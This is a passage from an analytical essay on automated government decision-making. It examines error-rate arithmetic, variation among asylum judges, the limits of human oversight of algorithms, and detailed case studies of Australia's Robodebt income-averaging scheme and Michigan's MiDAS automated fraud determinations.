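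| Disparate performance | Error rates differ between groups | COMPAS produced unequal rates of false positives |

The first three flaws concern the gap between a target and a legal purpose. The most direct is a mismatch between the two, which matters more here than in social science because researchers often use proxies to study groups, whereas an agency uses them to decide what happens to one person. The developer's goals may also differ from the public's. Wang and colleagues give the example of police who want to issue more speeding tickets when society wants safer roads.

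The gap between a legal duty and a model's objective can remain even if the model's prediction is correct. A model might accurately predict that a benefit recipient will miss her next appointment. The agency could respond by sending a reminder, arranging a phone call or preparing to stop her payments. Officials can't choose among these based on the model's accuracy, so they have to look to the statute. The gap then widens through Goodhart's law, because people who understand the score can adapt to it, which puts everyone else at a disadvantage.

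Contestability is closest to the idea of a duty owed to an individual. On their project page, Wang and colleagues illustrate it with the Dutch benefits affair, in which they say an algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of fraud. This overstates the role of the algorithm, which only helped select applications for checks.

The other three flaws would remain even if the target matched the law exactly. The problem of unequal errors follows from arithmetic:

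false positive rate = detection rate × (1 − precision) / precision × p / (1 − p)

Here p is the share of a group that the agency has overpaid, and precision is the share of flags that are correct. In an invented example, a model detects 80% of overpayments in each of two groups of 10,000 people, and half its flags in each group are correct. If the agency has overpaid 200 people in the first group, the model wrongly flags 160 of the 9,800 people who were not overpaid, or 1.6%. If the agency has overpaid 1,000 people in the second group, the model wrongly flags 800 of the other 9,000, or 8.9%. A person who owes nothing is over five times as likely to be flagged in the second group because the agency has overpaid more of the other people in it.

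Wang and colleagues conclude that developers and agencies should have to justify such systems before using them. Their argument covers fewer systems than the paper's title might suggest. It excludes hand-coded welfare rules, so it has little direct bearing on Robodebt. A model that looks for existing mistakes in benefit claims resembles the systems it covers but does not predict a future event. Some of their evidence is also partial or circumstantial, including all of the evidence on one life insurance model. They attribute this partly to developers' secrecy.

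The critics accept that decisions with higher stakes need more justification, so their objections apply much more strongly to a score used to stop someone's payments than to one that leads to a short, fair review. They suggest alternatives such as simple published categories or a lottery among people who meet a minimum standard. Random selection would treat recipients equally, but an agency would need far more reviews to find as many overpayments as it could with a score.

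### How much human decisions vary

Defenders of automation can reply that human discretion often fails to give people individual justice. Some of the best evidence comes from *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007), a study of US asylum decisions. Its data include 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges between January 2000 and August 2004. Clerks assigned nearly all cases at random within each court, so judges in the same court should have seen similar mixes of strong and weak claims.

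Colombian asylum applicants in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. The differences were also large for applicants from 15 countries that produce many successful claims, comparing only judges who had decided at least 100 of these cases.

| Immigration court | Lowest grant rate | Court average | Highest grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 6% | 52% | 91% |
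| Los Angeles | 10% | 41% | 83% |
| Miami | 3% | 23% | 75% |

Chance can't explain gaps of this size. The strictest judge in Miami granted 27 of 958 claims, when the court's average rate would have produced about 220. The differences have also lasted. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), from a research group that analyses government data, reports that San Francisco judges' grant rates over six years ranged from 4.8% to 97.1%.

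This is strong evidence against assuming that human decisions are careful, but it does not show which decisions were right. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues point out that a judge with an unusual grant rate may be deciding fairly while the others are not. A model trained on all the decisions would learn a blend of the judges' habits. As Wang and colleagues put it, automating past judgements preserves all the limitations of human judgement except inconsistency.

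More recent figures show why consistency is a poor measure of justice. Judges denied 94% of asylum claims in June 2026, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). With an average that high, most judges must be reaching similar results, but their decisions haven't necessarily become more accurate. The government fired many judges, and 279 were fired or resigned in fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Among 130 judges who decided cases throughout 2021–26, three-quarters denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021. TRAC notes that government policy and the mix of cases also affect these rates, so the figures don't prove that judges gave in to pressure, but they do suggest that leaving decisions to people offers limited protection when a government wants a particular result.

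Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommended better training and more independent appeals, but not quotas for granting asylum. The immigration lawyer Stephen Legomsky went further, arguing that society may sometimes have to accept inconsistency because drastic remedies carry their own risks (Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*). An agency could still use software to find unusual patterns and have another official examine the cases, which would address some of the variation without requiring every judge to match the average.

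### Whether people can supervise algorithms

Another common reply is that software should only recommend a decision, which an official then approves. That would at least avoid Michigan's practice of issuing fraud determinations with no human review. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies of this general kind and reviews evidence suggesting that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them. They often can't tell whether a recommendation is correct, and may defer to a wrong one or override a right one.

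Green argues that such policies can therefore make matters worse. An agency can justify a faulty system by pointing to the official who approves its output, then blame that official when something goes wrong.

Some evidence is more encouraging. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes a study of a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores reports of possible child maltreatment. Staff reduced the racial bias in the tool's recommendations by overriding some of them. Another study cited in the paper found that the same staff knew little about how the tool worked and made a game of guessing its scores. But they could still draw on information from the calls. An official who sees only the data the program has already used, and has two minutes for each file, is in a much weaker position.

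Saxena and Guha's two-year study of a child welfare agency found that algorithms could create extra work for caseworkers, who had to repair the disruption the algorithms caused. One simple tool that supported caseworkers' judgement led to better outcomes, but the agency had to invest heavily to use it properly.

Green proposes moving the main safeguard to before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to show that the decision was suitable for an algorithm and produce evidence that its reviewers could supervise the algorithm. The public could then review and approve the plan. This could stop an agency from relying on a reviewer who has no realistic chance of noticing mistakes. It can't replace a hearing for the woman in the spare room, because no review before launch could consider her circumstances.

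## Was the law misunderstood or set aside? Robodebt

Rules as code and legal alignment both rest on the hope that a system built from the statute will make lawful decisions. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a hard test of that hope. A better specification might have prevented most of the harm if its designers misread the Social Security Act 1991, but they could have disregarded that specification too if they knew what the Act required and went ahead anyway.

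The evidence is unusually detailed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 government documents. It referred six people to the federal National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its conclusions in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). Two Federal Court judges also described the scheme at length when approving settlements.

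### How the department raised a debt

The Department of Social Services was responsible for policy and for the Act. The Department of Human Services paid benefits and recovered debts under the name Centrelink.

The payments department had compared its records with the tax office's for years. Before 2015, its officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. They averaged a person's income over several fortnights only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that the result was accurate.

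Robodebt used the same tax data but dropped most of the investigation. It began with pilots in 2015 and moved online in 2016. The software followed fixed rules, so officials had chosen every step. The table compares those steps with the law. It follows the Royal Commission's overview of the scheme, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints.

| Step | What the department did | What the law required |
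|---|---|---|
| Find a discrepancy | Compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with what the recipient had declared | Further evidence, because a discrepancy does not prove an overpayment |
| Demand an explanation | Sent letters with phrases such as "You need to tell us" | A formal notice under a separate statute, if the recipient was to be obliged to answer |
| Work out fortnightly income | Spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year, which meant dividing by 26 | The recipient's actual income in each fortnight |
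| Decide that a debt existed | Relied on the average if the recipient did not reply, could not disprove it or confirmed the employer's total | Evidence that the department had overpaid the recipient |
| Add a penalty | Charged a 10% "recovery fee" | Evidence that the recipient had failed to report a change in income |

Even people who cooperated could end up with a false debt. The department asked them online to confirm the employer's name and the total they had earned. Many did so because the total was right and nobody had warned them that the department would average it.

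Recipients had difficulty disproving the average. They had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had closed. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, and officials could have foreseen that the software would average the income of most of the others. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

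The Federal Court later declared when such a debt was invalid. Justice Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, listed four conditions that must all apply:

- the benefit depended on the person's fortnightly income;
- the department assumed that she had earned more in a fortnight than she reported;
- it derived that assumption by averaging tax data over a longer period;
- it had no evidence that she probably earned a constant amount, and nothing else to support the assumption.

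The declaration does not rule out averaging when, for example, an employer confirms that a person earned the same wage every fortnight. Designers could have turned it into a simple check that stops the software from raising a debt from averaged income unless the file contains other evidence of what the person earned.

### A false debt of A$2,275

The benefit formula from the earlier invented example, with its A$150 allowance and 50-cent reduction, shows how averaging creates a debt. Suppose a man earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then loses his job and spends the other 13 on benefit with no income. He correctly reports that he earned nothing, and he owes nothing. The department's method gives a different answer:

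yearly income = 13 × A$1,000 = A$13,000

averaged income = A$13,000 ÷ 26 = A$500 a fortnight

supposed overpayment = (A$500 − A$150) × 50% = A$175 a fortnight

false debt = 13 × A$175 = A$2,275

With the 10% penalty, the department would demand A$2,502.50.

If the employer had told the tax office the exact dates of the job, the software would have spread the A$13,000 over the 13 fortnights he worked, and he would have had no debt. But employers did not have to give any period more precise than the tax year. Two people with identical earnings could receive different demands because only one of their employers had given exact dates.

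Averaging could also hide part of a real overpayment. Suppose a woman with the same earnings claimed benefit all year and reported none of them. She was overpaid A$425 in each fortnight she worked, or A$5,525. Averaging gives an overpayment of A$175 in each of 26 fortnights, or A$4,550, so she would be charged A$975 too little. The Act measured income by the fortnight to help people who claimed only while they were out of work, and averaging was hardest on them. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, points out in an article for Austaxpolicy that students were also badly exposed, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

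Goodhart's law does not explain this error, because a yearly average never tracked an irregular worker's fortnightly income.

### From a compliance idea to a budget measure

The best evidence of an honest misunderstanding comes from the scheme's first months. The National Anti-Corruption Commission quotes a June 2014 minute in which an official in the payments department wrote that the legislation "is not a barrier" because a section of the Act allowed averaging. The official thought the obstacle was departmental policy, which permitted averaging only as a last resort. Social security agencies had used averaging in that limited way for more than 30 years, so compliance staff would have been familiar with it.

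Other early documents show what the officials wanted from the scheme. In July 2014 a lawyer in the payments department worried that the debt figures would be inaccurate, and suggested that letters refer to a possible debt without giving an amount. The official who had written the June minute told colleagues that this "would appear to defeat the purpose".

Lawyers in the policy department were more direct, advising late in 2014 that the Act required officials to consider actual fortnightly income, so averaging might be inconsistent with it. Policy staff added that averaging did not accord with the legislation and could produce wrong debts. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* dates the legal advice to November and notes that the Royal Commission found no evidence that the advice reached the payments department at the time. But that department knew of the objection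 by February 2015, when its officials briefed ministers that the policy department had said the plan would need a change in the law.

The government was looking for savings. Scott Morrison, who became Minister for Social Services in December 2014, had said in an interview that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Notes of his meeting with senior officials in January 2015 include the words "Integrity package by Budget". The Royal Commission described a "pervasive sense of pressure" that spread down through management (quoted by Justice Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*).

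On 20 February 2015 Morrison signed the briefing, agreeing that the departments should develop the plan and work on the legislative change it needed. By 3 March officials had drafted a budget proposal that did not mention averaging. They wrote in it that the new approach would not change how the department assessed income, and that no legislation was required. A cabinet committee approved the measure on 25 March.

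The Royal Commission considered it "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed the plan had fundamentally changed. The proposal still included 866,857 reviews covering three tax years, and the forecast of gross savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed about 43 years to complete the reviews. The department could finish them quickly only if it stopped collecting evidence of what people had earned each fortnight.

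To make the scheme lawful, parliament would have had to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier. The Royal Commission thought such a bill would certainly have met opposition in parliament and from the public. Leaving averaging out of the proposal avoided that debate.

### Forecast and actual savings

The forecast came to about A$1,270 for each review. It was based on the assumption that hundreds of thousands of discrepancies in old records meant as many recoverable debts. But officers had already reviewed the roughly 20,000 most promising files for each of those years, and had probably collected most of the money that could be recovered.

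The budget package that contained Robodebt was forecast to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this measure. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts the cost to government agencies at A$971 million, excluding compensation, and Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal* gives a net cost of A$565.2 million. If both figures use the same accounts, the scheme saved about A$406 million before its costs. The comparison with the forecast is rough, because the package included other measures and the government later extended Robodebt to more years. The shortfall is still very large, and the Royal Commission wrote of the "unreality" of the projected savings.

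According to Justice Murphy, the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each, and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. While the scheme was running, a manager who measured performance by debts raised or money collected would have recorded these results as a success.

Officials did not evaluate the pilots properly before expanding Robodebt, and an honest estimate of savings would probably have stopped it. A defender of targets could therefore fairly argue that the scheme failed by its own measure. But an accurate estimate would have shown only that the scheme was a bad investment. Averaging would have been just as unlawful if it had saved A$1.7 billion.

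### Warnings from 2016 to 2019

After September 2016 the payments department sent 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officers had once reviewed in a year. By January 2017 newspapers were running many stories about false debts, and one reported a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organizations, had written to the minister in December to explain that averaging produced inaccurate results. From then on, nobody running the scheme could reasonably have been unaware of the objection.

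The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, opened an inquiry. The policy department then obtained new advice from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that officials could use averaged income "as a last resort" when a recipient gave no information. The lawyer cited no statute or court decision for this. The department gave the Ombudsman the new advice but left out the 2014 advice that contradicted it. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials supplied the 2014 advice and said the process had since changed to let recipients correct the tax data. The Royal Commission found this untrue, because the plan had always included that opportunity.

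In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system's business rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements" and that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. Ministers cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. But the business rules the Ombudsman had approved departed from the statute, which is a warning for anyone who plans to audit automated systems.

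Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could reconsider benefit decisions. Its members set aside a number of debts because averaging alone did not prove what a person had earned. The payments department disagreed, so it should have asked the policy department to consider appealing. Instead, it corrected those cases as the tribunal directed and kept averaging other recipients' income. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so few outsiders knew about them.

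In August 2018 an outside law firm sent the policy department draft advice that averaging tax data was not permissible. The department did not have the advice finalized or act on it. The following year two recipients asked the Federal Court to review their debts. Government lawyers told the payments department that it could not prove the first recipient's debt by averaging, and the department recalculated the debt as nil in the hope of ending her case without a ruling. At the lawyers' suggestion it also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers. In September 2019 he advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without other evidence that the person had earned a steady income over the exact period the employer had reported.

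That advice led the government to settle the second case, brought by Deanna Amato. The court declared that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019, shortly before the parties made the settlement formal, a minister announced that the department would stop raising debts from averaged tax data alone.

### Refunds and the two settlements

Recipients began a class action on the day of the announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the part of the claim seeking the return of recipients' money, and the government promised refunds. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement that added A$112 million. Money magazine reports that more than half of the recipients got less than A$300 each.

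Justice Murphy called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration" and thought senior officials should have seen the problem with averaging. But he found little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful, and recalled the saying that, given a choice between a "stuff-up" and a conspiracy, one should usually choose the stuff-up. This is the clearest judicial statement of the view that officials misunderstood the law, but he made it two years before the Royal Commission reported and without many of the documents the Commission later made public.

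Two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, used those documents to challenge the first settlement. They wanted to add a claim of misfeasance in public office. They would have had to prove that officials acted unlawfully and either knew this or were recklessly indifferent to it. They would also have had to prove that the officials intended the harm, knew it was likely, or consciously disregarded the risk.

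The government settled again, without admitting liability. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) puts the total at up to A$548.5 million: A$475 million in compensation, up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. Justice Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026, when about 116,000 people had registered for a share. He allowed the company that had funded the case A$35 million of the compensation, about half of the A$71.25 million originally planned.

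People who repaid more than they owed can receive A$1,750 without proving further loss. Others with an averaged debt can receive A$1,000 if they show that it harmed them. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, including relatives who developed a psychiatric illness after a death to which a Robodebt materially contributed. Another category covers people who were found to have owed at least as much as they had repaid when officials recalculated their debts from better evidence. These people really had been overpaid, but averaging gave the department no lawful way to tell their debts from false ones.

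Under the ordinary rules, the compensation could have reduced people's benefits. *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, records that a bill to prevent this entered parliament on 10 September 2026 and became law on 18 September. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax, recovery arrangements and income* adds that an exemption from income tax will follow. *New robodebt class action settlement*, from Services Australia, the agency that replaced the payments department, states that the fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028.

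Because the parties settled, no court has decided whether any official committed misfeasance. Justice Beach thought the case for misfeasance was stronger from 2017, when the problems were already apparent, than in 2015.

### What the two commissions found about individuals

The Royal Commission used a sealed chapter to set out its case against the six people it referred to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which later quoted from the chapter. That commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

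| Person and role at the time | Royal Commission's findings on referral | National Anti-Corruption Commission's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, a general manager in the payments department | Knew that the budget proposal concealed averaging and its legal problem, and did nothing to ensure that Cabinet was properly informed | Corrupt conduct: he intentionally misled officers of the policy department in 2015 during preparation of the cabinet submission |
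| Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of the policy department | Knowingly engaged in conduct that was intended to mislead the Ombudsman in 2017, or had that effect | Corrupt conduct: she intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 |
| Catherine Halbert, a senior official in the policy department | The same finding as for Wilson | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel of the payments department | Dishonestly refrained from advising in 2017 that averaging was unlawful, and overstated the arguments for it in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
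| Kathryn Campbell, secretary of the payments department | Was knowingly involved in misleading a cabinet committee in 2015, and acted in 2017 to keep the scheme's unlawfulness from the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, Minister for Social Services | Knew that the proposal involved averaging and had been warned about the law; the Royal Commission asked whether he knew the proposal was misleading or dishonestly avoided finding out | No corrupt conduct |

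The anti-corruption investigation questioned all six people and 33 other witnesses in private hearings over 35 days. It applied the civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Criminal courts cannot use key admissions that witnesses made during the investigation.

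The later conclusion should carry more weight on whether a particular person acted corruptly, since it followed a second examination of the evidence on that question. It does not replace the Royal Commission's account of the scheme as a whole, which the anti-corruption body was not tasked with re-examining. Corrupt conduct is also a narrow category, covering breaches of public trust and conduct that could undermine the honest or impartial work of public officials. A minister or official can fail badly at a legal duty without acting corruptly. In its public report, for example, the Royal Commission found that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. That finding concerns ministerial responsibility and is compatible with the conclusion that he was not corrupt.

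In both findings of corruption, an official misled another institution that should have been told about the law or the plan. In 2015 an official in the payments department misled officers of the policy department, whose lawyers understood the legal problem. In 2017 an official in the policy department misled the Ombudsman, who had the independence to report that the scheme was unlawful. Some of the people who let Robodebt continue may therefore have honestly believed that it was lawful, partly because others had deceived them.

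### What a better specification could have prevented

Some of the harm came from ordinary bad engineering. The online system sometimes deleted income that people had declared. It could also count the same earnings twice when employers' names did not match. Nobody had tested the screens with recipients before the launch. A careful specification and a few months of testing would have prevented much of this.

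A specification drawn from the Act would also have made averaging harder to hide. It would have required income for a particular fortnight, so a programmer would have had to write down that the figure was calculated from a longer period's total. A lawyer or an outside expert could have spotted the substitution in minutes. Recipients might have spotted it too if their debt notices had explained the calculation.

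The central legal requirement, though, was clear and would not have been hard to put into code. The policy department's lawyers had stated it in 2014. Meeting it would have meant obtaining payslips or employer records for a large share of the files, and the forecast savings depended on avoiding that work. Officials left the lawyers' objection out of the budget proposal, and they could have left out an objection from a law-following AI system in the same way.

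The Royal Commission's recommendations on budget proposals therefore deal with disclosure. Every proposal should state whether it needs a change in the law to be lawful (recommendation 15.1). Any legal advice on that question should accompany the versions that go to other agencies and cabinet ministers (15.2), with a statement of whether the Australian Government Solicitor, which provides legal services across government, has reviewed and agrees with it (15.3). The standard wording should make clear who has advised on which legal risk (15.4). When the two agencies propose measures to recover money, they should document the basis for their assumptions, including the source of the data (15.5), and give the finance department enough material to test them (15.6). The Commission separately recommended a legal framework and an auditor for automated decisions.

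Under these rules, the 2014 advice should have reached the ministers who approved the scheme. An official could still evade the legal checks by describing the plan inaccurately, as happened in 2015. The rules on savings would make that harder. A finance official who asked how a department that reviewed 20,000 files a year would complete 866,857 reviews would soon have learned that it planned to do them without evidence of fortnightly income.

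The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since implemented the recommendations on the budget process and on agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman. The Commission considers them sufficient to prevent the corrupt conduct it found from recurring. Holmes was less confident, writing that lasting change would depend on the government of the day because "culture is set from the top down".

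The way the scheme ended supports her caution. The department could set aside its lawyers' advice, the tribunal's decisions and years of public criticism because none of them obliged it to stop averaging. It changed course only when a recipient's case was about to put the question to a court whose ruling would bind it.

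## Can an inference replace a legal finding? Michigan's MiDAS

Robodebt used averages to estimate people's income, which the department could have established by collecting payslips. Fraud is harder to establish because it also depends on what a person knew and intended. Yet Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used software to conclude, thousands of times, that people had deliberately deceived it.

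The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, went live in October 2013. The most detailed account of how it worked is in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five former benefit recipients. Judge David Lawson called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed "logic trees", branching sets of fixed rules that the agency had written.

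### What counted as fraud

A fraud determination meant that the person had knowingly and intentionally misrepresented or concealed information to obtain benefits unlawfully, so an overpayment alone was not fraud.

The distinction mattered because fraud carried a penalty on top of repayment. The penalty was twice the overpayment for sums under $500 and four times for larger ones, so a person found to have intentionally claimed a larger sum owed five times the overpayment in total. The agency told one plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, to repay $7,095 and added a penalty of $28,380.

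Michigan law also specified who had to make the finding. The same court noted in a 2021 opinion, also titled *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, that the agency had to "designate representatives" who would examine claims and "make a determination of the facts". The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) lists other safeguards that plaintiffs relied on in a separate case. State law gave people notice, a reasonable time to supply information and 30 days to request a hearing. Before the state could take a federal tax refund to recover a fraud debt, federal law required notice, 60 days to present evidence, and consideration of that evidence. Constitutional due process required the notice to describe the alleged misconduct specifically enough for the person to answer it.

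### From a discrepancy to a fraud determination

MiDAS compared people's benefit records with information from employers and government agencies, going back as far as six years, and flagged mismatches. The plaintiffs in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a case decided by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, alleged that the system did not check whether a mismatch was the employer's mistake.

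Some mismatches came from "income spreading", which averaged earnings as Robodebt did, but over a quarter of a year. A truthful report of no income in some weeks could therefore conflict with the average. The agency's notice to another plaintiff, Khadija Cole, listed her earnings as $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014. That pattern suggests the software had spread quarterly wages of $9,534.85 evenly over 13 weeks. The agency calculated an overpayment of $362 for each week, $4,706 in total, and a penalty of $18,824.

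After MiDAS flagged a case, it sent the person a questionnaire. People who had chosen online correspondence had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14. The questionnaire did not tell people what the agency suspected them of. It asked whether they had intentionally provided false information, and then why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. The possible answers included "I needed the money" and "I did not understand how to report my earnings".

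Some of these answers automatically led to a finding of fraud, even if the person also stated that she had not given false information on purpose. Missing the deadline had the same result. An earlier version of the form had warned people about this, but the new one did not. The district court found that MiDAS was not programmed to determine whether anyone had intended to mislead the agency.

The system usually issued its determinations at night. In the file of a third plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, changes made within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. are marked "batch", which meant the step was automatic. MiDAS then sent two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, along with a list of overpayments. One notice explained why the person had been ineligible, but not why the agency thought she had lied. If she did not appeal within 30 days, the system sent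 a demand for payment and arranged to take her tax refunds. The agency could then take part of her wages.

Staff handled some cases themselves, but they used the same logic trees. In Michelle Davison's file, employees' names appear beside nearly every step. The agency sent her questionnaire to an address she thought she had already left, and the post office returned the first determination. After Davison gave the agency a new address in December 2014, it sent a second fraud determination there but did not resend the questionnaire. She won a late appeal in 2017. Human involvement did little to protect her because staff still applied a rule that treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud.

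### What silence can prove

An agency can sometimes infer intent from circumstances, and it often has to because few people admit to fraud. If a man works full time for six months and certifies every week that he has no job, it is reasonable to infer that he meant to deceive, because an honest person would be unlikely to do this. A data match can supply part of the evidence.

Silence is much weaker evidence, since honest people also fail to answer letters. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people have been overpaid, 200 because they lied and 800 because of a mistake. If 60% of the liars and 50% of the honest people ignore a questionnaire, 120 liars and 400 honest people will be silent. Silence then raises the probability that a person lied from 20% to only 23%. A rule that treated every silent person as a fraudster would be wrong about 77% of them.

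Many people in Michigan had ordinary reasons not to reply. The agency posted questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended. Teddy Broe, a plaintiff in the Michigan Supreme Court case, missed the agency's messages for this reason and faced a demand for more than $8,000. Cahoo admitted deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. Deleting them was careless, but it is poor evidence that she had lied to the agency in 2013.

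The agency needed a way to close a case when nobody answered. It could have used the employer's records, if those were good enough, to decide whether it had overpaid someone, and left the question of intent open. But CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that advised on MiDAS, wrote that agency policy allowed a finding of intentional misrepresentation "even if the claimant fails to respond". The logic trees made that finding mandatory.

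A faithful encoding of Michigan's fraud law would have shown that a finding of intent was missing. It could have left intent for someone else to decide, as the 1980s program for the British Nationality Act did with "good character". MiDAS instead supplied the finding by default.

At least one official, Stephen Geskey, testified that he had recommended against the fraud logic trees because findings should rest on "competent material and substantial evidence", and that his advice "went unheeded". Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency, was a defendant in the lawsuit, so he had a reason to distance himself from the design. It is unclear which director received his advice.

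Sharon Moffet-Massey, who became director in April 2014, said that automated fraud decisions were unprecedented and that staff had no reason to think the law prohibited them. She had the feature turned off around August 2015, after employees warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month the US Department of Labor told her that every fraud determination needed "a complete investigation" and that an automated system could not make one. The Michigan agency replied that it could find no such limit in the federal rules. Geskey drafted one of the letters saying so. Unlike the Robodebt documents, this evidence does not show that those in charge knew their method was unlawful, although state law already required designated representatives to determine the facts.

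### Three figures that measure different things

Accounts of MiDAS often use three figures as if they described the same cases.

| Figure | Cases it covers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 53,633 | Fraud cases flagged from late 2013 to mid-2015 | The number of accusations, right or wrong |
| 93% | Just over 22,000 determinations that the state later reviewed | The share in which the reviewers found no fraud |
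| 8% | Fraud findings that people appealed | The share that judges affirmed |

The first two figures appear together in Michigan Public's *State review*, a public radio report. The 93% applies only to the reviewed cases, which the system had decided without active human oversight, so the two figures can't be multiplied to get about 50,000 false accusations. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, which reprints a 2017 Detroit Free Press investigation, reports that the agency acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations in that group. The agency was still reviewing about 28,000 other findings in which staff had played some part, and these had a lower but still significant error rate.

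The 8% comes from a state audit published in February 2016 and is the share of determinations that judges affirmed among those they heard. Its similarity to the share of reviewed determinations that held up, about 7% given the 93% figure, is partly a coincidence. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed*, the other 92% of appeals included cases that judges reversed, modified, dismissed or sent back to the agency. A case sent back may still end in a finding of fraud. Judges also sided with the agency in only 21% of appeals that did not involve fraud, so some of the problem lay in how it handled appeals generally. People who appeal are also not typical of everyone the agency accuses.

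The 93% figure is the best estimate of how often MiDAS was wrong when it acted alone, because reviewers examined cases whether or not anyone had appealed. The Sixth Circuit, repeating the plaintiffs' complaint, attributed the review to the state's Auditor General, while press reports attribute it to the agency. The result is more persuasive if the agency did the review, since it had little reason to exaggerate its own mistakes.

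However, the figure is only the share of accusations that were wrong, so it doesn't measure how much fraud the system missed. A reversed finding also doesn't prove that the person had reported everything correctly. Mendyk conceded that she had misreported her wages but said it was a mistake. She and Cole later admitted fraud in agreements with the agency during their bankruptcies. The agency had once demanded more than $32,000 from Mendyk, and her agreement required her to pay $6,793.70, so she had a strong reason to sign whether or not she had lied.

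For the whole period, the error rate was probably lower than 93% but still very high. Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused. If each person had only one case, that would be about three-quarters of the 53,633 cases.

### Records the system could not read

Some of the false accusations came from missing data. Records the Free Press obtained suggest that the agency failed to transfer some information from its old mainframe and corrupted or lost some of the rest. CSG reported in May 2014 that the documents behind converted earnings cases were "often no longer available". Officials would neither confirm nor deny a fault in the transfer.

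Judges who heard appeals had noticed the problem by spring 2014. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, had accurately reported that he quit his job in August 2013, but MiDAS accused him of fraud. An agency representative conceded at the hearing that Kester had not committed fraud, and the judge blamed a "glitch" in the new system.

In another case, Gregory Saltzman opened a new claim but did not register for work, which the law required. The agency paid him for months, then accused him of fraud. The judge called its evidence "laughable", pointing out that failing to register does not improve anyone's chances of receiving benefits.

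The system could even treat someone who had replied as if he had not. Nathan Gazza faxed a form to the agency, which stored it in a separate document system. MiDAS could not read scanned documents there, so it never processed what he had written. A judge reversed the fraud finding in January 2015.

Better data would have prevented these errors, and a current language model could read a faxed form or a handwritten explanation. But under the same rule, the system would still have determined that a person who never received the questionnaire had committed fraud.

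### Costs, recoveries and the penalty fund

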